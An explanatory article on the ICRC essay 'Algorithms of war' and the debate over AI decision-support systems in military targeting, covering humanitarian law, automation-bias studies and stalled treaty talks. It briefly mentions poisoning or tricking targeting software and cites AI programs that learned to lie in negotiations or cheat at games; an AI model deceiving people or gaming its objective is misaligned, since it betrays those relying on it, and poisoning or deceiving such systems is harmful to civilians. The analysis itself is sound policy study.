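# "Algorithms of War": the ICRC essay on AI decision support in armed conflict

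## What the 2023 essay argues and the rules of war behind it

*Algorithms of war*, by Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, is an essay on software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to advise people who plan and order attacks in war. It appeared on 24 October 2023 on Humanitarian Law & Policy, a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC is the neutral body that states have mandated to protect people affected by armed conflict and to promote the law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL). Supporters of the software say that it will spare civilians and speed up decisions. Stewart and Hinds accept only on conditions that it will spare civilians, and they argue that speed often puts civilians in more danger. They conclude that the software may inform human judgement about the use of force but cannot displace it.

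Stewart and Hinds both worked for the ICRC in Geneva. Stewart, its adviser on militaries and armed groups, was a former New Zealand Army officer with more than twenty years in the field, including in Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen. Hinds, a legal adviser, had advised the Australian government on international law and served as an army reservist. These details come from *Algorithms of war*, the essay's republication on Wavell Room, a British website about military affairs.

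Most public argument about AI in war at the time concerned autonomous weapons, which attack without a person choosing the particular target. Nineteen days before the essay appeared, the heads of the UN and the ICRC asked states to agree on a treaty about such weapons by 2026, in the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* (2023). In August 2026 they were still asking for negotiations to begin, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stewart and Hinds wrote about advisory software because it had received less attention. Lack of attention was still a common complaint eighteen months later, when a group of legal scholars, in the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* (2025), called the advisory tools largely unregulated and under-scrutinised.

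### Advice and autonomy

Stewart and Hinds use the term AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) for computerised tools that use AI to display, combine or analyse data, and in some cases to recommend or predict, to help people make decisions in war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The weapon's sensors trigger a strike when they detect something that matches a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle.

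Suppose an army is hunting for a mobile rocket launcher. An AI-DSS scans hours of drone video, marks one truck as a probable launcher and shows it to an officer with a suggested strike. The officer watches the video, asks staff what else they know about the truck and the street, and decides whether to order the attack. With an autonomous weapon, the officer might instead send a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives on a target, to strike the first vehicle that fits the launcher's profile. The officer would then know what kind of target the weapon should hit, but probably not which vehicle it will hit, when, or on which street.

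The boundary between decision support and an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person decides on the particular attack after seeing the machine's output. It does not depend on AI, since a landmine contains none and still counts as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The ICRC's position paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (June 2019, updated 2020) accordingly treats an AI system that directly initiates an attack as, in effect, an autonomous weapon. The boundary is less clear in practice, because an officer who approves every suggestion within seconds still formally makes the decision but contributes very little to it. Much of the essay concerns how people end up in that position.

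### The rules on attacks

The essay's legal argument relies on a few rules, most of them in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and some other military powers have not joined the treaty, but the ICRC finds parallel rules in customary law, which develops from the general practice of states.

The rule of **distinction** obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". That last condition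 is hard to apply for any system that works from stored data, because an object's status can change. A school is a civilian object, may become a military objective when troops set up a firing position in it, and is a civilian object again once they leave. When in doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian and that a building such as a house or a school is not in military use.

**Proportionality** applies even when the target is lawful. Commanders must not launch an attack if they should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The treaty contains no formula for weighing lives against advantage. The test concerns what a commander could expect beforehand, so the judgment depends heavily on the quality of the information available at the time.

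Article 57 of the Protocol requires **feasible precautions**. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

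Jean-François Quéguiner, an ICRC lawyer, examines what "feasible" requires in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006). He argues that armies have no duty to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them. If they are in doubt, they must get more information before they attack, and if time has passed since they planned the attack, they must check that nothing has changed. Stewart and Hinds add that commanders must base decisions on information from all sources available to them at the relevant time. The ICRC recommends that in cities these sources include open ones such as the internet. Supporters of AI-DSS therefore have a respectable legal argument that an army with a reliable tool for finding civilians in a mass of data could breach the rules by not using it.

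Responsibility belongs to people, since software cannot be held liable. Planners seldom see a target themselves and work from reports, so Quéguiner describes a chain of responsibility in which each participant is liable for their own part. Intelligence services are liable for unreliable information, and commanders are liable if they had reliable information but still decided wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. In the Swissinfo interview *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons* (2024), Hinds said that anyone applying the law to an attack that involved an AI system could ask whether it was reasonable for the commander to rely on the output, and whether the commander took all feasible precautions.

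### What Stewart and Hinds grant, and what they doubt

The essay opens by conceding that people could well make better decisions and expose civilians to less risk, to the extent that AI-DSS allow quicker and wider collection and analysis of information about, for example, where civilians are. Stewart and Hinds take this point from the ICRC's 2019 paper. Both texts state it conditionally, and neither cites an operation in which it came true. Stewart and Hinds add that users should check any output against several other sources, as they should with any intelligence, but with more care because the accuracy of an AI system's output can be extremely hard to verify.

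Stewart and Hinds first urge caution because AI systems can fail. Some failures have traceable causes, such as biased, corrupted or deliberately poisoned data. Opponents can also trick the systems, and could, for example, make a targeting aid identify school buses as enemy vehicles. When one algorithm's recommendation feeds a second, and the second feeds a third, a small fault at the start can skew everything after it and be almost impossible to trace. (Even if the stages fail independently, three that each go wrong one time in twenty will all be right only about 86 per cent of the time.) Stewart and Hinds add that AI systems sometimes behave in ways that neither users nor developers can explain.

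The essay supports most of these claims with examples, but almost none come from war. It mentions face-recognition software that misidentifies people with darker skin, map software that ignored changed road conditions, fatal crashes of self-driving cars, programs that learned to lie in a negotiation or cheat at a computer game, and a drop in performance on a mathematics problem by GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI has long since replaced. These cases show that AI systems can fail in such ways, but a commander cannot learn from them how often a particular targeting aid fails, or whether it fails more often than the analysts whose work it takes over. Stewart and Hinds present the school bus example as a hypothetical.

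"Algorithms of War" also argues that AI-DSS influence human decisions, even though they do not "make" them. This is partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without challenging it or looking for contrary information, especially when time is short. The essay cites a study in which false AI outputs misled radiologists, and the attacks by American Patriot air-defence batteries on friendly aircraft in 2003. These cases are better evidence than the list of software failures because they involve trained professionals and, in the Patriot case, a real war. But neither involved an AI-DSS for choosing targets, and the essay does not estimate how common or how large the effect would be among officers using one.

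### The argument about time

Tempo is the speed at which a force decides and acts, relative to its opponent. Stewart and Hinds call the ability to increase it "probably the most cited reason" for using an AI-DSS. They object that increased tempo often creates additional risks to civilians. They cite no source for that general claim, but infer it from military practice. To reduce civilian casualties, armed forces use what they call tactical patience, deliberately slowing a decision to see more, understand more and find more options.

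Supporters of the technology argue that if software does the slow preparatory work faster, the commander has more time to be patient at the end. Stewart and Hinds answer that this risks oversimplifying how targeting works, because people need time at every stage and not only before the final order. The disagreement depends on whether the staff would have learned anything important during the hours the machine saves, and whether commanders spend those hours watching the target or move on to the next attack. Stewart and Hinds have no data on either question.

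"Algorithms of War" bases its case for *seeing more* on pattern of life, an assessment that observers build up over time of who is present around a possible target and how they move. Computers cannot speed this up, because observers have to watch civilians' routines as they happen. Old footage is a poor substitute if the situation has changed, as it had in Kabul in August 2021, when an American drone strike killed ten civilians during the evacuation. This shows that some observation cannot go faster, but not that an army with an AI-DSS will do less of it.

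The argument about *understanding more* is that officers who work through a plan themselves learn about the ground, the enemy, the civilians nearby and the drawbacks of the alternatives, while officers who receive a finished plan from software do not gain that knowledge. Stewart and Hinds quote General Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and refer to observations that automated aids can make users less alert and less aware of their surroundings. They connect this to Article 57, since a planner who understands the situation poorly is less able to verify a target. The argument is plausible and could be tested by comparing staffs that plan with and without an AI-DSS, but Stewart and Hinds cite no such comparison.

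Extra time also creates more options, including not using force. Other units can move into position and resupply, commanders can issue warnings, and civilians can take shelter, stock up on food and water, or leave. Stewart and Hinds cite NATO's handbook on protecting civilians, according to which the chances of civilian casualties fall greatly when there is time to plan deliberately. They also cite US Marine Corps doctrine, under which there is little excuse for poor planning if time is available and "there is no advantage to acting more quickly". That condition is a large concession, because people who want faster decisions usually have in mind situations where there is such an advantage, for instance when a rocket launcher is about to fire or drive off.

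Doctrine of this kind is based on experience, not measurement. Quéguiner's article offers something closer to field evidence from the 2003 war in Iraq. It relays a Human Rights Watch report that American assessments of likely civilian harm usually worked rather well for targets planned in advance, but that there was often no time for a sufficiently precise assessment when targets appeared suddenly. This gives some support to Stewart and Hinds's view, but it does not isolate the effect of speed, because sudden targets differ from planned ones in other ways too.

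### The "human-centred" conclusion

Stewart and Hinds end by calling for a "human-centered" approach that considers both the people whom AI may affect and the obligations of those who use AI or order its use. For the people affected, developers should limit the damage from tools built for military advantage, but they could also build tools to protect civilians, such as software that alerts troops to the presence of civilians or recognises the red cross and other protective emblems. Stewart and Hinds derive their central rule from the obligations of those who use AI or order its use. The rule is that AI-DSS "should inform but cannot displace human judgment" in decisions that put people's lives and dignity at risk. They want the promise of greater civilian protection tested against what is known about the systems, their users and the effects of tempo, but they do not ask for a ban on AI-DSS.

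To support the rule, Stewart and Hinds cite statements by states about autonomous weapons, the US Department of Defense's law of war manual, which places the duty to comply with the law on persons and not on weapons, and a Chinese code of AI ethics to similar effect. These sources are good authority for the view that humans remain responsible, but weaker authority for the further claim that AI advice must not displace human judgement, because a commander could in principle be legally responsible for a decision to follow a machine. The ICRC closes much of this gap by arguing that applying the definitions of a combatant and a military objective requires judgements about context and values that cannot be fully reduced to a quantitative formula, so a person has to make them. Stewart and Hinds largely take this for granted.

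The ICRC had already reached this conclusion in its 2019 paper, which called for a "genuinely human-centred approach" and described AI systems as tools to augment human decision-makers, not replace them. The legal reasoning was the same. IHL is addressed to humans, and combatants cannot transfer their responsibility for the judgements it requires to a machine, software or an algorithm. The ICRC also had an ethical reason, which was to preserve a measure of humanity in war. It warned that keeping a human in charge would not be enough alone, because of automation bias, the time people need to intervene, and the risk that people shift responsibility onto the system, which it called the "moral buffer".

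The 2019 paper contains an early form of the argument about tempo. The ICRC wrote that designers and users may need to keep decision-making at "human speed", and not let it accelerate to "machine speed", to preserve human judgement. Its reason was that the people who bear the legal duty must be able to carry it out. Stewart and Hinds kept that reason and added the claim that slower decisions lead to fewer civilian deaths.

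## Three positions on AI advice in military decisions

### The case for wider use

Advocates of AI-DSS point out that people often make targeting mistakes without them. Analysts tire late in a shift, misread images and miss a report that a colleague filed an hour earlier. In *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2024), the ICRC likewise wrote that targeting mistakes with horrific civilian death tolls happen much too often. Advocates therefore argue that an AI-DSS can save lives even if it makes errors, as long as a staff makes fewer deadly mistakes with it than without it.

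CNA, an American research organisation, made a case of this kind in 2022 in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. Like Stewart and Hinds, advocates propose software that gives alerts about civilians and recognises emblems. They also suggest that software could gather residents' online posts about which buildings are still occupied. It could help with weaponeering, the choice of a weapon and how to use it, for instance by showing that a smaller bomb would destroy a command post and leave the flats next door standing. Some states already compute their estimates of incidental civilian casualties and give commanders the result as one input into the proportionality judgement. The ICRC accepts that careful use of such tools could reduce harm, so the dispute is mostly about whether armies will build and use them that way.

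There is some reason to doubt it. The ICRC observed in the same report that militaries seem to be building more and more datasets for identifying targets, but that it is unclear whether they invest as much in data on the people and objects they are not allowed to attack. A classifier trained on thousands of examples of launchers but few of ambulances will be bad at recognizing ambulances.

Defence ministries also tend to say they want the technology to gain an advantage over opponents. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the political risk analyst Kyle Volpi Hiebert describes a January 2026 memo in which Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered staff to find and remove bureaucratic barriers to AI tools. Hegseth wants AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to do work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding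 a target to striking it. Weeks later, according to press reports Hiebert cites, American forces relied on Anthropic's language model Claude for operations in Iran. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-supported targeting platform, and helped to assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate how the fighting might go.

Chinese leaders may also want AI partly because they distrust their own officers. Hiebert reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggest this motive, after analysing thousands of procurement requests from the Chinese military since 2022. More than half of the most senior officers have lost their posts in a corruption crackdown. That motive is nearly the reverse of the ICRC's reasoning, because it treats the officer's judgement as the part of the system that needs replacing.

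An advocate can argue that military advantage helps protect civilians, because an army that decides too slowly against a capable opponent may lose territory and the people who live there. But this argument applies only where speed affects who wins, and it offers little to civilians on the other side.

### The ICRC's position from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 report restated much of Stewart and Hinds's argument as the ICRC's own legal view and added a test of which tasks suit an AI-DSS. The ICRC considers AI more appropriate for tasks with a finite set of possible outcomes and good test data, such as supply, transport planning or choosing between available weapons. It considers AI ill-suited to open-ended inference about why a person is doing something or what an enemy intends.

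The law on attacks often depends on that kind of inference. A civilian who carries a crate towards the front may be supplying fighters or moving house. A hotel can become a military objective because the enemy plans to put troops in it, and the signs of such a plan vary from case to case. The ICRC would therefore trust software more to choose the bomb than to decide whether the hotel is a target.

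The ICRC also warned that no AI-DSS can fix a targeting policy that breaks the law. If an army's rules already allow too many people to be targeted, the software will apply those rules faster and on a larger scale. This makes it harder to credit or blame the software for what happens in a war, since officers' instructions may matter more than its error rate.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on AI in the military domain. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, has an annex with 16 "preliminary" recommendations on AI-DSS. The first recommendation restates the essay's central rule and extends it to decisions that put people's liberty at risk, because the annex also covers detention.

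Seven recommendations deal with design, testing and review. Developers should build interfaces that do not overwhelm users. To let users challenge an output, the interfaces should show how the system got from its inputs to its answer, how it weighted the data and how old the data are. The data should cover where civilians are and how they move. Developers and users should reduce bias related to gender, race, ethnicity or disability. Tests should include an opponent who tries to deceive the system, civilians who behave realistically, and users who may trust the output too much. Developers should test again after any change that alters what the system does, and should tell users if it has only worked in simulations. The ICRC also asks states and developers to consider building systems specifically to protect civilians. The remaining recommendation concerns legal reviews.

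The other eight concern use. Armed forces should first ask whether they need an AI-DSS for the task at all, and then use it only for tasks and settings in which it has been rigorously tested and reviewed. They need doctrine and procedures for it. They should train users to understand how it works, how an enemy could attack it and how their own habits of mind could mislead them. They should also stay in direct contact with detainees rather than manage them through a screen.

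Most of these set out what armies and developers "should" do. The ICRC reserves "must" for a smaller number of demands. The most absolute is that AI-DSS must never form part of nuclear command-and-control systems. Another is that an AI-DSS must not generate target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. Without that rule, an army could have one program draw up descriptions of people to kill and a drone hunt for them on its own, and still call the first program decision support, even though no person would receive its advice and decide whether to attack.

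The ICRC also says that users must not rely on AI-DSS outputs as the sole basis for a legal assessment, such as whether a building is a military objective. This is firmer than its 2024 wording, which said only that relying on one system's output was "unlikely" to meet the duty to assess all reasonably available information. The usual cross-check against other intelligence helps only to the extent that the intelligence is independent. If the drone footage, the phone data and the written summary have all passed through the same software, their agreement is weak evidence.

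The recommendation on legal reviews builds on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC reads "method" to include AI systems that influence how forces use their weapons, so software that only recommends targets needs a review too. Reviewers must examine both the technology and how people behave with it, including automation bias. This goes considerably beyond the usual weapons review, since a weapon such as a rifle doesn't produce recommendations that soldiers might trust too readily.

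States must also update the review whenever they use the system in a new way or modify it so that its function or effects change. That could happen often with language models. Hiebert reports that on 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, allowed six months for removing its models, and struck a replacement deal with OpenAI the same day. By the ICRC's standard, replacing the model in a targeting platform would probably require a new review. But the United States has not joined the Protocol. States that have joined conduct the reviews themselves, and Article 36 does not require them to publish the reviews, so outsiders would struggle to find out whether one had examined automation bias.

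The recommendation on tactical patience is much weaker than its place in the essay suggests. Armed forces "should consider" how to maintain it. The ICRC wrote in 2024 that this "will likely require" deliberately slowing some steps, and in 2025 that it "may involve" doing so, but did not specify which steps or for how long. The recommendation on failures is more definite. After using an AI-DSS, armed forces should review how reliable it was, how users responded to it and what happened to civilians. If they find a problem with reliability, safety or compliance with the law, they should have a process for suspending the system until they have fixed, re-tested and re-reviewed it. The ICRC proposes no outside body that could order a suspension, so the armed forces using the system would have to make that decision themselves, even in the middle of a war.

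*Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a March post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, describes AI-DSS as fully integrated into current armed conflicts. In October the ICRC published a public guide to these systems, *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on AI decision support. An undated companion guide, the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on AI in the military domain, is blunter than the 2024 report. It says that new technologies of warfare often increase the risks to civilians rather than making battlefields safer, though it gives no figures for how often this happens. It also attributes "inherent unreliability and unpredictability" to AI-DSS.

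The ICRC nevertheless continued to call for new law only on autonomous weapons. That call is the subject of its *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026), published a week after the October guide. On 24 November, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), made a broader call at the UN Security Council for human control over hostilities, whatever the weapon, technology or method of war. This includes advisory software, but the principle is too broad to settle whether such software needs a treaty.

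### Calls for tighter limits

A third group thinks recommendations are not enough. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), a post on the ICRC's blog, the lawyer Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez objects that armed forces have hastily deployed AI to help them select and engage targets. Legal scholars such as Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey also want stricter limits on AI-DSS. The scholars whom the Asser Institute brought together in 2025 asked for immediate safeguards, and a report from the University of Southern Denmark raises legally binding norms as one option.

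Their best argument draws on the ICRC's own warning that the officer who bears the legal duties may become a "human rubber stamp". If that is common, the law's main safeguard fails in practice but still appears to work, because every order has an officer's name on it. The same armies that chose to work at that speed would then decide whether to follow voluntary recommendations.

It is hard to say what a binding rule would forbid. An autonomous weapon is an object with sensors and a warhead, but an AI-DSS may be a general-purpose language model that summarises both supply requests and intelligence on targets. Inspectors could not tell from the software alone which tasks an army uses it for, so a treaty would probably have to regulate uses, which are harder to verify. Still, several of the ICRC's "must" recommendations could become treaty rules with little redrafting, particularly those on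 nuclear command and on feeding AI-DSS output to autonomous weapons that target people.

### Why the ICRC treats weapons and advice differently

The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain. It would limit all others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and restrict how long, over what area and how many times they may strike. The ICRC reasons that someone who cannot know exactly what a weapon will hit can hardly apply distinction and proportionality to the particular strike.

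A commander who receives a recommendation does not have that problem, so it is reasonable to begin with existing law, provided that commanders actually exercise judgement. However, the ICRC says in its 2025 submission that "additional legal instruments" may reinforce existing law where necessary, and that their form may vary with the use of AI.

AI companies have set similar limits. Hiebert recounts that Anthropic lost its Pentagon business after refusing to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or, until the models were reliable enough, for fully autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI's national security chief defended the company's replacement deal by saying that the models would run only in the cloud, so nobody could integrate them directly into weapons or sensors. Neither company's conditions would stop a model from recommending a target to an officer. People who want tighter limits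 are therefore asking for a restriction that the leading treaty proposal does not contain and that suppliers have not imposed.

### Rules without the major powers

Even voluntary commitments have lost support. Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of international summits that produce non-binding declarations on military AI, including AI that gives advice. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the declaration at the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the early 2026 summit in Spain, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel declined. The 2026 declaration drew on an expert commission's proposals that military AI should comply with international law, that people should be responsible for it from design to use, and that no AI program should be able to authorise a nuclear strike.

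Michael Horowitz, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, saw a wider problem in this. In a February 2026 piece that Hiebert quotes, he warned of a growing gap between international talks focused on risks and constraints and the speed at which militaries are adopting AI. He argued that UN negotiators risk becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". The objection is serious because a rule that the main users of military AI reject will protect few of the people they attack, and REAIM had not asked for binding commitments.

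Hiebert replies that middle powers should write a code of conduct anyway and keep it ready until the military powers see its value. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times about autonomous weapons, argue that a binding instrument is possible even if some states resist, and point to the 156 states that voted in November 2025 for a UN resolution on the dangers of such weapons. The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions give their argument some support. Both have helped to curb production and use even among states that never joined, according to the ICRC's 2024 report. But the ICRC also complains in the report that some members now treat the treaties as peacetime commitments to abandon when a threat appears.

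In a paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC adds that some of the most effective bans came before armies had widely used the weapon, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in the 1990s. That is a good reason to restrict autonomous weapons quickly, but it does not apply to AI-DSS, which the ICRC blog says are already everywhere.

Events since then have mostly supported Horowitz's diagnosis. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, met in Geneva to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations. Magnus Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the meeting agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".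 The work is to run until 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC said it regretted the outcome. If states cannot agree to negotiate about weapons that pick their own targets, the same forum is unlikely to set binding limits soon on software that advises a human officer.

For now, protecting civilians depends largely on what officers do with the advice. The remaining factual disputes are whether trained users notice when a system is wrong and whether faster decisions lead to more civilian deaths.

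## Whether people catch the system's mistakes

The value of a human check depends on how many mistakes reach the reviewer and what share the reviewer catches. Suppose one program finds vehicles in drone video, another identifies each vehicle's type, and a third links it to an armed group. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 143 of every 1,000 results will contain a mistake. A reviewer who catches half of those results will miss about 71, while one who catches a tenth will miss about 128.

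Stewart and Hinds worry that a fault in one step could skew the next. This need not add to the 143 faulty results, since a result with a wrong first step is already counted. But it can make the fault harder to see, because the later outputs will fit the earlier mistake. If the first program mistakes a water tanker for a launcher, the third may find a rocket unit that seems to own it.

### How often the system is wrong

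The essay's main example of unexplained AI behaviour is the fall in GPT-4's score on a mathematics problem, from 83.6 to 35.2 per cent in three months. The figures come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 versions of the model on 500 questions. Each question asked how many "happy numbers" there were in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

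The fall can be partly explained, although the essay calls it inexplicable. The prompt told the model to reason step by step. The March version did, and its answers averaged more than 2,000 characters, but the June version mostly gave only a number. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions over the same months, from 30.6 to 48.2 per cent.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected, in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The study's first version had asked whether numbers were prime but used only primes. When they tried non-primes as well, the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was working out the answer. Chen and colleagues later added non-primes, and the March model still did much better,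 scoring 84 per cent against the June model's 51. The distinction between behaviour and ability is still sound. But a headquarters whose tested procedure stops working after an update still has a problem, which is a good reason to follow the ICRC's advice and test again after every significant change.

The models that armies use in 2026 are far better at mathematics. A more current concern is how often they guess instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) takes the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In September the rate was 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor. An army that chooses its model carefully can therefore spare its reviewers many confident wrong answers, although a factual quiz is very different from an intelligence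 file.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, its software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot batteries shot down both aircraft and killed three crew members. American Patriot units attacked only 11 targets in the whole campaign (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*), so almost one attack in five hit a friendly aircraft.

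Stewart and Hinds cite a finding by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board also found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Communications were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone", with little idea of what other radars were detecting. Even a more sceptical crew would have lacked the information to correct the software.

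The board also thought that the largely automatic operating procedure suited a heavy missile attack better than the war in Iraq, where the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With that many friendly flights, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen. The same is true of any system that searches a city for a small number of fighters among a great many civilians.

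Hawley, who studied the incidents for the Army Research Laboratory, supports the essay better than the passage it quotes does. Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the operators' training did not reflect this. Crews practised rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley warns against blaming the crews, who in one sense did what the Army had trained them to do.

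Patriot is still an imperfect parallel for an AI-DSS. A crew that believes a missile is coming has very little time, and may die if it waits. In a largely automatic system, the crew's task is also closer to stopping an attack than to deciding on one. Officers considering a recommendation to bomb a building can often wait a day and ask for more intelligence. The parallel is much closer when they have to approve a strike on a vehicle that is about to drive away.

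### Radiologists and false advice

The essay's other case is a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes in detail. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product that did not actually exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

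| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are large effects, and when the advice was wrong, even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right. Experience gave more protection in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, though the study had only nine readers. When an AI system falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clear dropped from 63 to 23 per cent, while the share for very experienced readers did not change.

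The results of a large Swedish trial look very different. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women who were randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In AI-supported screening, AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read the scan. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8 per cent in the standard group. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women.

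The trial measured how well the whole arrangement worked, not how often radiologists overruled the AI when it was wrong, so it is compatible with the experiment. If Dratsch's very experienced readers used a system that was wrong once in 50 times instead of 12 times in 40, and deferred to it just as much, they would be right about 82 per cent of the time overall instead of 71. They would be no better at catching the system's mistakes, but it would make far fewer of them.

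This is good evidence for people who want wider use of AI-DSS, since it shows that a team can improve even if its members don't reliably catch the machine's errors. But that result depends on a well-tested system and a way of finding out who was right. Gommers and colleagues could count the cancers that doctors diagnosed in the two years after a scan. An army that bombs a house may never learn who was inside, so it may not know whether its system is wrong 1 time in 50 or 12 times in 40.

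### Experiments on military decisions

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide. They then got a second opinion, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The opinion was right or wrong at random. When it was attributed to an algorithm, people who knew least about AI switched 20 per cent of the time, those who knew a little more switched 25 per cent of the time, and those who knew most switched 16 per cent of the time. These figures include switches to the right answer, so they measure people's willingness to defer rather than their mistakes.

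In May 2025 the same two researchers and a colleague at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, gave the task to 236 cadets. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the algorithm was wrong on the easier aircraft, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but being told this barely affected civilians.

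This result is the best evidence against the view that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. Kahn and colleagues think military education helps explain it, but acknowledge they cannot prove this. The cadets were volunteers and had never had to approve hundreds of targets in a week.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice from the algorithm in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. These figures are probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, so they seem to count a cadet who was right from the start, and kept the answer when the algorithm agreed, as rejecting correct advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an algorithm in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice.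 The analysis has 516, so it almost certainly includes those in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. The 8.3 per cent figure has a similar flaw, because it includes cadets who were already wrong and had no reason to switch. The share of cadets who gave up a *correct* answer must be somewhat higher.

Unjustified distrust of a system can kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

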